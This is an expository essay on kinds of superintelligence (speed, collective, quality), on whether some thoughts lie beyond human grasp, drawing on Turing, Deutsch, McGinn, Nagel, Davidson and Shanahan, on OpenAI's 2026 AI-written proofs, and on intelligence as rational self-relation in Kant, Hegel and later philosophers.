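A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Speed superintelligence*. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example, a computer emulation of a whole brain. Running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. These figures are about right, since a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds, and a five-hour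 afternoon would contain almost six years of uninterrupted work.

To an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, everything else would seem to slow down by the same factor. A teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem to last about 75 minutes, less than the several hours Bostrom imagines. A person's one-minute answer to a question would seem to last about a week.

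The benefit of extra speed therefore depends on how much of a job is thinking rather than waiting. The figures in this table are invented, but the contrast between the projects is realistic.

| Project | Thinking | Waiting | Time for a person | Time at 10,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 10 years | None | 10 years | About 9 hours |
| Designing and making a new chip | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years | About 1 year |
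| Developing and testing a drug | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | About 6 years |

At a million times human speed, a proof that would take a person ten years would take about five minutes. A six-year drug trial would still take six years, because its length depends on how long the treatment takes to act in patients' bodies. A negotiation would still depend on how quickly the people on the other side respond.

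A fast mind could shorten some of the waiting by getting more out of existing data or choosing better experiments. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, mentions that such a mind might also cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world. But a simulation can replace an experiment only if we already understand what is being simulated, and nobody understands the human body well enough to do without drug trials.

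More thinking also can't make up for missing measurements. Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that small errors in weather data grow over the length of a forecast, and that many kinds of longer-range prediction need exponentially more measurements. But people are probably not close to these limits. In a large forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

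Whether extra speed counts as extra intelligence depends on the definition. It doesn't count under Legg and Hutter's formal measure, because the environment always waits for the agent's next move. Bostrom's 2014 definition can include it, since performance improves with speed whenever time is short.

### Clock rates are a poor guide

Some arguments for enormous speed-ups compare computer chips with neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second. If the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what physics allows. It leaves out the calculation that determines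 whether a neuron fires, but expects that calculation to be short too.

The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for real AI systems. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of a language model on an A100, an AI chip from 2020 whose clock ticks about a billion times per second. When the chip is used efficiently, a single matrix multiplication, the basic operation of such models, takes about 100 microseconds. A model might need 200 of them in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At 20 milliseconds per token, the model produces 50 tokens per second, which is close to human reading speed. Newer hardware changes these numbers, but the clock rate alone still doesn't determine the model's speed.

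The chip can handle many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make it finish any single request sooner. For the same reason, estimates of the brain's total computing power don't show how fast a machine would think. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an estimate that 10^15 calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match human performance on tasks. A machine could reach that total by running a huge number of slow calculations at once.

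Dedicated hardware might change this. One commenter on the post estimates that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in its network could run about a million times as fast as a brain, but would need an enormous amount of silicon. Someone points out in reply that signals would take time to cross such a large machine. The first commenter also expects the physical world to limit research at speed-ups well below a million.

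It is safer to time people and machines on the same task at the same quality. A commenter on the post estimates that language models write about 20 times as fast as a quick typist, while computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people. In 1997, ordinary computers needed far more time to think than the best human chess players to match their play. No single number can therefore express how much faster machines think than people.

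### Many minds working together

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies and universities don't qualify, even when they outperform their individual members. A million copies of an excellent engineer might qualify if they organised themselves well and could handle medical or legal problems as easily as engineering ones.

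A system made up of many workers is best at jobs that divide into independent parts. Ten thousand translators can translate 10,000 letters in the time one translator needs for a single letter. Ten thousand mathematicians can't divide up a proof this way if every step depends on the one before. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, a million workers can finish it at most 20 times as fast as one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one.

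Workers also have to communicate. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 people form 499,500. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparable fast mind could therefore do at least as well as a group at any task. The possible exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

Variety matters because it stops everyone from making the same mistake. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of one mind have the same 60% chance but all give the same answer, they will be right only 60% of the time. Giving the copies different information or telling them to try different methods would help, but it wouldn't correct an unquestioned assumption they all share.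 Even using different models may not be enough, since Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the same research failures in models from two companies.

Copies of an AI system have advantages over human colleagues. They start with the same skills and may share the same goals, which would remove some common causes of conflict. They could also exchange information faster than people can read and write. In Tetlock's forecasting contest, teams did better than comparable individuals, even though each member had to learn much of the same material separately. Sotala reports that teams' Brier scores were 0.05 to 0.10 lower after the first year. Brier scores measure error, and on this scale 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Sotala thinks AI systems that shared what they learned more easily could gain more from working in teams.

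The history of science suggests that adding people may speed up progress much less than proportionally, but the reason is disputed. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with everything their colleagues publish. Others reply that earlier scientists solved the easier problems. One describes how the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do, while later ones required a carefully assembled stack of ultra-thin layers. Well-coordinated copies of an AI system could speed up science a great deal if organisation is the main problem, but more minds of the same quality would help less if the remaining problems are harder.

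### A test for quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. This definition doesn't explain "qualitatively", which Bostrom explains mainly by comparison with animals, which can't acquire many human abilities even with intensive training.

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) counts a machine as qualitatively superior to us only if we couldn't get the same advantage by making human-level AI faster, larger "in any relevant sense", or more numerous. Shanahan takes the term "AI+" from Chalmers but relies less than Chalmers on a scale of intelligence, since this test compares a machine with enlarged versions of a human-level mind.

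The test should cover only what the enlarged mind can do itself. Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A fast mind, for instance, might use its extra centuries to design a better kind of mind. If that counted as getting the advantage through speed, hardly any advantage would pass the test.

Our advantage over chimpanzees probably comes from more than brain size. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Sotala cites an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that evolution can enlarge brains fairly quickly, so the path from chimpanzees to humans would have been much shorter if only size mattered. If he is right, a chimpanzee with a brain four times as large would still lack some of our abilities, because its brain would be organised differently.

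Perfect memory is probably an advantage of degree rather than kind, because a fast enough mind could make up for lacking it. A good library doesn't fully replace perfect memory, since people look things up only when they know what they are missing. Someone who remembered every scientific paper might notice that a result in one field solved a problem in another. A fast mind with a library could look for such connections by comparing each paper with every other. For a million papers, that is about 500 billion comparisons. At a minute each, they would take one person about 950,000 years, but a mind a million times as fast would finish in less than a year.

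A working memory that holds thousands of items is harder to classify. People usually track only about three causes when they imagine how events will unfold, according to research that Sotala cites, while computer models can include tens of thousands of variables. But adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not let it keep more in mind, and people's capacities may differ because some are better at ignoring irrelevant information. A huge working memory passes Shanahan's test if "larger" refers only to hardware, but fails if it refers to any capacity we can count.

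A large group can also make up for its members' limited working memory, if we compare only results. No one person can understand every detail of a modern airliner, yet companies design them. A group can therefore match the results of a single mind with a larger working memory, even if nobody in the group understands how all the parts fit together. Whether such a mind differs in kind from the group depends on whether exceeding human cognition means understanding more or only performing better.

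A new sense passes the test easily, because making a blind mind faster or larger, or adding more minds like it, would not give it sight. But passing shows only that the machine has a different way to perceive. Bats have sonar, for example, but don't exceed us in much else. Instruments can also give people the same information, as an infrared camera does by showing heat as colours. With a natural sense, however, the brain also sorts the information quickly and without effort. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a machine could have similar dedicated software for subjects in which people rely on slow reasoning. Such a machine might spot a flaw in a proof as easily as we recognise a face, but a fast enough reasoner could perhaps find the same flaw step by step.

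### When more becomes different

These cases suggest an argument that every supposed advantage in quality is really one of degree, and that people could close any gap with more time, storage and information. Notebooks extend our memory, colleagues divide up problems too large for one person, and instruments detect what our senses miss. Given enough time and paper, a person could even work through any computer program by hand, including one that ran a superintelligence.

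A large enough difference in amount can decide whether a mind can do something at all. Someone who could hold only one word in mind at a time could not follow a sentence, and a notebook would not help, because reading the notes takes the same ability. Some ideas may require holding a thousand things in mind at once, which would put us in the same position. Working through an artificial system's program by hand would not solve this, because following the steps is different from understanding them, and nobody would live long enough to finish.

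A task can be too long for a human lifetime without requiring a different kind of intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as able to do intellectual tasks that people can't do "in practice". In practice, nobody can multiply two numbers of a million digits each by the school method, because it would take about 30,000 years at one digit-by-digit multiplication per second. But a machine could do it just by working through the same steps faster.

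We could investigate whether a machine's advantage in a particular ability is one of degree or kind by giving human-level minds more time, better memory aids and more colleagues, and measuring how their results improve. If the results keep rising towards the machine's level, its advantage is probably one of degree. If they level off far below it, whatever we add, the case for a difference in kind becomes stronger. A plateau isn't proof, because the group may be badly organised or may need far more time than we can give it. We also can't run the experiment until someone builds a machine with the ability.

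GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why each kind of increase should be tested separately. With the Standard harness, more reasoning effort never made up for lacking the memory that the Provider Adapter supplied. More memory counts as "larger" on Shanahan's test, so this was not a difference in kind, but someone who varied only the reasoning effort might have thought it was.

*AI as IA* remarks in passing that "super" intelligence typically means "just more of the same", that is, more human intelligence. This is a fair criticism of speed and collective superintelligence, though 10,000 years of thinking in every calendar year could still change the world a great deal. It also applies to Bostrom's general definition, which requires only much better performance. Bostrom does allow for new mental abilities in quality superintelligence, but the comparison with animals doesn't tell us what they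 would be. Shanahan proposes a specific one, freedom from a metaphysical habit of thought that faster or larger human-like minds would share. The lack of other examples is weak evidence that there are none, since we may be as unable to describe such abilities as a chimpanzee would be to describe algebra.

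## Whether there are thoughts no human could grasp

Many people explain superintelligence by saying that it would be to us as we are to dogs. A dog can learn its name, the way home and what it means when someone picks up the lead, but no teacher could get it to understand calculus. In the same way, people say, a superintelligence would have thoughts that we could never follow. As an argument, the comparison runs:

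1. People have thoughts that dogs can't grasp, however long the dogs try.
2. A superintelligence would exceed people by as much as people exceed dogs.
3. Therefore a superintelligence would have thoughts that people can't grasp, however long they try.

This also assumes that there is no threshold between dogs and people beyond which a mind can grasp anything that any other mind can. If there is such a threshold, a superintelligence could be as far above us as we are above dogs and still have no thoughts that we couldn't eventually follow.

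Computers passed a threshold of this sort. A simple pocket calculator will never play chess, because nobody can load a new program into it. A home computer from the 1980s can, and with enough time and extra memory it could run any program that today's fastest supercomputer runs, even though the supercomputer is more than a billion times as fast.

The last threshold could lie just below us without this being a suspicious coincidence, because creatures that had not passed it might be unable to discuss the question. Anyone discussing it would then already be past the threshold. This reasoning applies to language, since nobody can discuss anything without it, but it doesn't rule out a further threshold above us. Some philosophers would say there can't be one because nothing lies outside reason itself, but the best-known argument for the same conclusion comes from the theory of computation.

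### The universality argument

The argument has two premises:

1. Any universal machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with paper and a pencil is a universal machine.
3. Therefore no mind can compute anything that a person with paper and a pencil could not.

Turing established the first premise in 1936. He described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and proved that one of them, the universal machine, can imitate all the others. We write the other machine's rules on the tape, and the universal machine repeatedly looks up the rule that applies and follows it. It may be very slow, but it gets the same result. The proof covers only machines of Turing's kind. The claim that they can do everything we would call computation is the Church–Turing thesis, which nobody has proved but nearly all computer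 scientists accept.

Turing also stated the second premise, writing that a man with paper, a pencil and a rubber who keeps to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine" (quoted in Svozil, 2019, *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times*).

The conclusion applies only to minds that work by computation. People disagree about whether human minds do, but an AI model is a program running on a computer, so the conclusion applies to it.

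The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle arrive at any explanation another being could. If our brains are too slow or our memories too small for some explanation, he argues, computers can supply the speed or memory we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. On this view, another mind could think much faster and know much more than we do, but we could come to understand anything it understood.

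Turing's result doesn't support so strong a claim. Mathematicians have found universal machines with only a couple of dozen rules. With enough training, a dog might learn to move coloured blocks according to such rules. The dog and an unlimited supply of blocks would then make up a universal machine, which could carry out every calculation in a calculus textbook without the dog understanding any of it. Universal computation therefore can't be the threshold that separates us from dogs. Svozil remarks that running such a procedure takes no specifically human capacity.

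A person can also carry out steps without understanding them. In 1980, John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but writes fluent replies in it by following a rulebook. Some critics answer that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person still doesn't, and the question here is what a person can understand. Someone working through a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position.

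Deutsch can reply that people do more than follow rules, because they invent explanations, criticise them and learn from one another. That is true, but it is a claim about human psychology, and no theorem about machines proves that this kind of learning can reach every explanation. A computer can load any program that fits in its memory, whereas an adult who wants to understand general relativity has to change their own brain by studying, and we don't know that studying can make every change an explanation might require.

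The history of science is evidence for Deutsch's view, because people worked out quantum mechanics even though nothing in our ancestors' lives required it. But that history includes only what people have understood, so it would look much the same whether the truths beyond our grasp were few or many.

### Enough time and memory

The first premise allows any amount of time, but human lives are limited. Suppose a language model does a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. At one operation per second, a person would need about 32,000 years to work out that word by hand. A person with a computer could do it in a moment, but the computer would be doing the work.

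Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the resources a task needs grow with the size of the task. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced it to philosophers in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), claiming that it offers insights into philosophical problems, not that it dissolves them. It matters here because "enough time" can mean very different lengths of time. A person who does one step per second might face one task that needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and another that needs 2ⁿ steps, so that the work doubles whenever the problem grows by one.

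| Size (n) | n² steps, by hand | 2ⁿ steps, by hand | 2ⁿ steps, at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 minutes | 12 days | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 4 × 10²² years | 40 trillion years |

If the work doubles each time a problem's size grows by one, a machine a billion times as fast as a person can solve a problem of size 50 in about the time the person needs for one of size 20. Neither will ever finish one of size 100. Even an enormous advantage in speed therefore lets a mind solve only modestly larger problems of this kind, and a superintelligence using the same method would soon get stuck too.

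A better method can help far more than a faster machine. If someone found a way to solve the second task in 2 to the power of √n steps, a problem of size 100 would take 1,024 steps, or about 17 minutes by hand. In October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made a discovery of this general kind for 3-SAT. This is the problem of choosing yes or no for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI says its model found an algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, are to check the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT.

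Even if they confirm it, the algorithm may be too slow for problems of practical size. But the claim shows how little we know about which tasks really need an impossible amount of time. A mind that knew many such shortcuts could do things that seem impossible to us, although we could use them too if we managed to learn them.

### Arguments that human thought has limits

A mind is cognitively closed to a truth if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who made the term familiar, thinks human minds are closed in this way to the explanation of consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains why it produces conscious experience, but in a 1991 passage that Shanahan quotes, he says that "our very cognitive constitution" keeps us from conceiving of that property.

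McGinn argues that neither of our two sources of knowledge can show us how the brain produces experience. We learn about our experiences through introspection, which doesn't reveal brain cells. We can study brain cells with our senses and instruments, but we never observe an experience among them. We form new scientific concepts to explain what we observe, and we don't need a concept of experience to explain anything we observe in the cells. A mind that formed its concepts differently might easily see how the two are connected. McGinn therefore considers the property that connects them an ordinary part of nature and attributes our difficulty in understanding it to the limits of our minds.

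He also points out that philosophers keep returning to the same unsatisfactory theories of mind and body. This is weak evidence, because people have been stuck before. Around 1900, some serious biologists thought chemistry could never explain life. McGinn's argument about how we form concepts is stronger, but physicists have formed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are very unlike anything we perceive.

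Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason to expect limits in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that anything with beliefs must have some built-in structure, and that any such structure will make some thoughts possible and exclude others. Noam Chomsky argued similarly that children learn language quickly from limited evidence because they are born ready for certain kinds of grammar, and that the same readiness would make other kinds hard or impossible for them to learn. He compares us to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one in which they must turn right at every junction whose number is prime. He calls the questions within our reach "problems" and those beyond it "mysteries".

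A universal Turing machine is a counterexample to the simplest version of this reasoning. It has a definite structure, with perhaps two dozen rules, yet it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. Chomsky himself stresses that a finite grammar produces an unlimited number of sentences. But an unlimited range can still leave things out, as the infinite set of even numbers leaves out 7.

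In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose mental age stays at nine. They talk and reason with one another, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. Other beings might understand things that we never could, just as we understand things that these people never could. This is a better comparison than one with dogs, because these people have language and can wonder about their own limits. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond their grasp, he would be right, even though he could not give an example.

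Nagel's story shows that language alone doesn't guarantee that a mind can grasp every thought. But Nagel stipulates that his nine-year-olds are limited, so the story doesn't show that we are. We don't know what such people would achieve with ten thousand years of written records to build on.

### Tools and translation

In medieval Europe, multiplying large numbers was often a job for specialists with counting boards. Ordinary nine-year-olds can now do it on paper because they are taught a better notation, Arabic numerals, not because their brains are better.

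Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry rely on this kind of improvement in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish being unable to grasp a theory intuitively from being unable to represent it at all. Nobody can picture a particle that has no definite position, but physicists can write down the mathematics of quantum mechanics and use it to make very accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments show at most that we cannot intuitively grasp the correct theory of consciousness, which would not stop us from finding and stating it.

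They are right that a person with books, instruments and colleagues can go beyond the limits of an unaided brain, though such aids help only a mind that is able to use them, as a dog's is not. Their distinction also allows that McGinn could still be partly right. If people could state and test the true theory of consciousness but it never made sense to anyone, many of us would say they had found the answer without grasping it.

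Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of a completely incomprehensible thinker makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what would show that creatures had a language if none of it could be translated into ours. He argued that to treat a noise as a statement, we have to connect it with what the speaker probably believes and wants, and that we can do this only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and reasonable by our standards. If every attempt to interpret the noise this way fails, he argued, we have no reason to think it is speech.

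Davidson also considered reaching an untranslatable language through a chain of translators. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us so, we should wonder whether we had understood them. People may one day face a similar question if an AI model they understand labels its output a summary of the thoughts of a model they don't understand.

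This is a strong argument against the possibility of a mind that shares nothing with ours, but that is an extreme case. A superintelligence could talk to us about the weather and our health and still have other thoughts we couldn't follow, just as adults have thoughts that the children they talk to can't follow. Davidson thought that even partial failures of translation don't establish a different set of concepts, because we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. That makes it harder to say exactly what we would be missing, but it doesn't show that we could learn it.

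Nagel objected that Davidson moves from what we could recognise to what could exist. A philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that nothing lay beyond their language, and he would be wrong. And if a machine used pages that nobody could read to build working engines, we would have good reason to think the pages meant something. Davidson could answer that we would be interpreting the machine by crediting it with the aim of building engines. That seems right, but knowing the aim wouldn't tell us how the engines worked.

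### A mind beyond metaphysics

Most people who expect there to be thoughts no human could grasp can't say what those thoughts would be about. Shanahan is more specific and describes a metaphysical habit that he thinks an artificial mind could escape.

Shanahan distinguishes four conditions. Infants and many animals are non-reflective, because they can't tell how things seem from how they are. A pre-reflective creature can tell the difference, so it can investigate the world and discover its mistakes. A reflective creature also asks whether everything it experiences might be an illusion, as Descartes did. Once someone thinks of themselves as a subject cut off from the world, they face questions about what the self is and how it relates to the body, and he thinks that neither evidence nor redefining our terms will answer them. A post-reflective mind has faced these questions and no longer feels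 the need to answer them, because it has given up the metaphysical division between subject and object that produced them.

Unlike McGinn, who thinks we lack a concept, Shanahan thinks a habit holds us back. We evolved to protect our own lives, so we treat the boundary between ourselves and everything else as a deep fact. An artificial system might not have this habit. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell, imagining creatures that regularly split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories each time. Between these events they live long enough to form connected thoughts and do science. Like Descartes, they could wonder whether everything was an illusion, but they would more naturally conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, I am". Questions about whether a particular self survives would hardly matter to them.

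Shanahan admits that some humans may have reached the post-reflective condition after decades of mental training, and he finds descriptions of something like it in the later Wittgenstein and in Buddhist and Taoist writings. He adds that these cases are rare and hard to verify, and that such a radical change in a human mind would have to count as pathological.

If even one person has reached this condition, human minds can reach it, although it may be very rare among them and normal among machines. We can also grasp the thought, since Shanahan explains it in ordinary English, but most of us would be unable to live by it. Whether living by it would be a cognitive advantage depends on whether the metaphysical questions are really confused, because if they have answers, a mind that has stopped asking them has lost something.

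Such a mind would also be hard to recognise. It would say nothing about metaphysics, but neither does a young child, and Shanahan concedes that their silences are difficult to tell apart. We would have to see whether the machine could explain what had troubled Descartes and why it was no longer troubled by it, but a system trained on philosophy books could probably produce such an explanation even if it were not such a mind.

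### Proofs written by machines

Mathematics is a good place to look for thoughts that people can't follow, because even a very long and abstract proof is either right or wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

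Discovering a proof, following it and checking it are different achievements. Discovering a proof means finding an argument that nobody has supplied. Following one means seeing why it works, well enough to explain the main idea to a colleague. Checking one means confirming that each step is allowed, which doesn't require seeing the main idea. Checking can also take much less work than discovering. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by trial division takes about two dozen attempts, while checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication.

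The model seems to have done most of the work of discovery. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model may also have chosen some of the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at the company would have thought of them, because some were so specific or went against what experts believed.

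Computers can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that Lean doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, and only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The other proofs still depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

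Even an approved Lean proof may not help anyone follow the paper that goes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. At the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

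Mathematicians have also had trouble following many of the 722 manuscripts. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Hindustan Times describes recent papers from AI companies as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

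So far, these difficulties look like differences of degree. A badly written proof is hard to follow whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a person can rewrite it to make it more readable, as someone did with the paper on the Riemann zeta function. The experts who found the sign error must have followed at least that part of the argument. Some of the ideas are familiar. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and credits the model with superhuman patience for assembling pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. One of the mathematicians behind the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

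The amount of material is also a problem. Someone who read one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to read all 722. OpenAI says it also has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, which it is withholding while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it. But people also write proofs this long. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills many thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and very few people have ever understood all of it.

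It will take years to find out whether any of the new proofs is beyond human understanding. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called it the start of a process and said that people need time to understand the work and connect it with existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If graduate students are learning the main ideas in ten years, the proofs were hard but within human grasp. A better candidate for a thought beyond our grasp would be a proof that Lean had verified but that experts still couldn't explain after years of work, even with the machine's help.

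In that case we would still understand the theorem, but not why it was true. McGinn and Nagel have in mind truths that we couldn't even state. We couldn't use Lean to learn that a machine had proved one of those, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone has to understand that statement to know what the machine has proved.

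## Intelligence defined as rational self-relation

The proof assistant Lean can reject a proof that contains an error. A mathematician who finds an error in her own proof also stops claiming to have proved the theorem and regards the mistake as hers to correct. Some philosophers think this relation to one's own thinking is what makes something a rational mind. Based on their view, we can define intelligence as rational self-relation, which means judging and acting with awareness of oneself as the one who judges and acts, and as answerable to reasons.

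Suppose Ana believes that her sister's wedding is on the 14th and that it is on a Saturday. She looks at a calendar and sees that the 14th is a Friday, so at least one of her beliefs is false. If she noticed the same conflict in a friend's beliefs, she could find it funny and leave it alone, but because these beliefs are her own, she no longer knows what to think about the wedding. She looks for the invitation, finds that the date is the 15th, and changes her mind.

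Ana judges when she takes a view about the date of the wedding. She is aware that both beliefs are hers, so it is up to her to resolve the conflict between them. She is also answerable to reasons, because she has to settle the date using evidence such as the invitation rather than her preference for a Friday. A pill that erased one of the beliefs at random would end the conflict without settling when the wedding is.

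A 2025 Hegelian post on the American Philosophical Association's blog goes further and places contradiction "at the heart of thought", but the definition needs only a weaker claim. Many people notice a conflict in their beliefs and put off dealing with it, but would still admit that something was wrong.

This awareness doesn't require watching oneself. In *Hegel against the machines*, Suther uses the example of driving. A driver is aware of driving and so tries to do it well, without stopping to examine her thoughts. Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar point about a man counting cigarettes. The man is absorbed in the cigarettes and isn't thinking about himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting.

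No English or German text seems to define intelligence in exactly these words (in German, *vernünftiges Selbstverhältnis*). *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence* (Hooke, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) perhaps comes closest. It holds that all animals have intelligence, but that in humans it becomes "intentional or self-reflexive" and includes an intention towards truth. The definition of intelligence as rational self-relation combines ideas that philosophers have mostly presented as accounts of reason, self-consciousness or mind.

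### Kant and Hegel

In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Immanuel Kant claimed that a person must be able to add "I think" to any of their representations, even if they don't always do so. A representation is anything that presents something to the mind, such as a perception, a memory or a thought. Kant argued that a representation to which a person couldn't add "I think" would be nothing to that person.

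The argument depends on the fact that thinking involves putting things together. In the first edition (1781), Kant discusses a line of verse whose words are divided among several beings, one word each. None of them thinks the whole line, because that requires a single thinker who holds all the words together. Ana's conflict also requires a single thinker. If she believed only that the wedding was on the 14th, and her brother believed only that it was on a Saturday, neither would have conflicting beliefs. Kant did not think this unity proved that the thinker is a simple, indestructible soul.

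Perception needs a similar unity. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani compares perception, as Kant describes it, to building a toy robot from Lego. The mind places sensations in space and time, keeps earlier ones available as new ones arrive, and recognises them as belonging to one object. The concept of a robot acts as the rule for which blocks belong and how they fit together.

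Kant called this self-awareness apperception and distinguished it from inner sense, through which people notice their own moods and sensations. He called himself an intelligence because his mind actively combines representations and doesn't just receive them. "An intelligence" in this sense is a being, not an ability that some people have more of than others. *Die künstliche und die natürliche Intelligenz der Gesellschaft* (Kettner, 2021) quotes Wilhelm Traugott Krug, Kant's successor at Königsberg, who wrote in an 1827 dictionary entry that we can call every human being, or every "I", an intelligence.

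G. W. F. Hegel, a generation after Kant, held that mind is what it takes itself to be. A woman who understands herself as a doctor, for example, accepts certain duties and can fail at them, so her self-understanding is part of what she is. But it isn't enough to make her a doctor. Hegel thought that people must also act on their self-understanding and that others must recognise it. For him, reason therefore depends on a society whose norms people share and can change, whereas Kant's argument about the "I think" could apply to a single thinker.

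### Rödl, Korsgaard and Boyle

In *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018), Sebastian Rödl argues that judging and being aware of judging are one act. When Ana judges that the wedding is on the 15th, she already understands herself as judging, and as judging correctly, without making a second judgement about her own mind. Rödl's view avoids a regress in which every judgement would need a further judgement about it, so that nobody could ever finish judging anything.

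Christine Korsgaard puts more weight on stepping back from one's impulses. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that an animal that can't reflect just believes what its perception strongly inclines it to believe, but a person can ask whether that impulse is a good reason for the belief. A person can also question her desires. A tired driver who wants to speed up can ask whether getting home ten minutes earlier is worth the risk. Korsgaard thinks people answer such questions partly from their conceptions of themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen, a view close to Hegel's.

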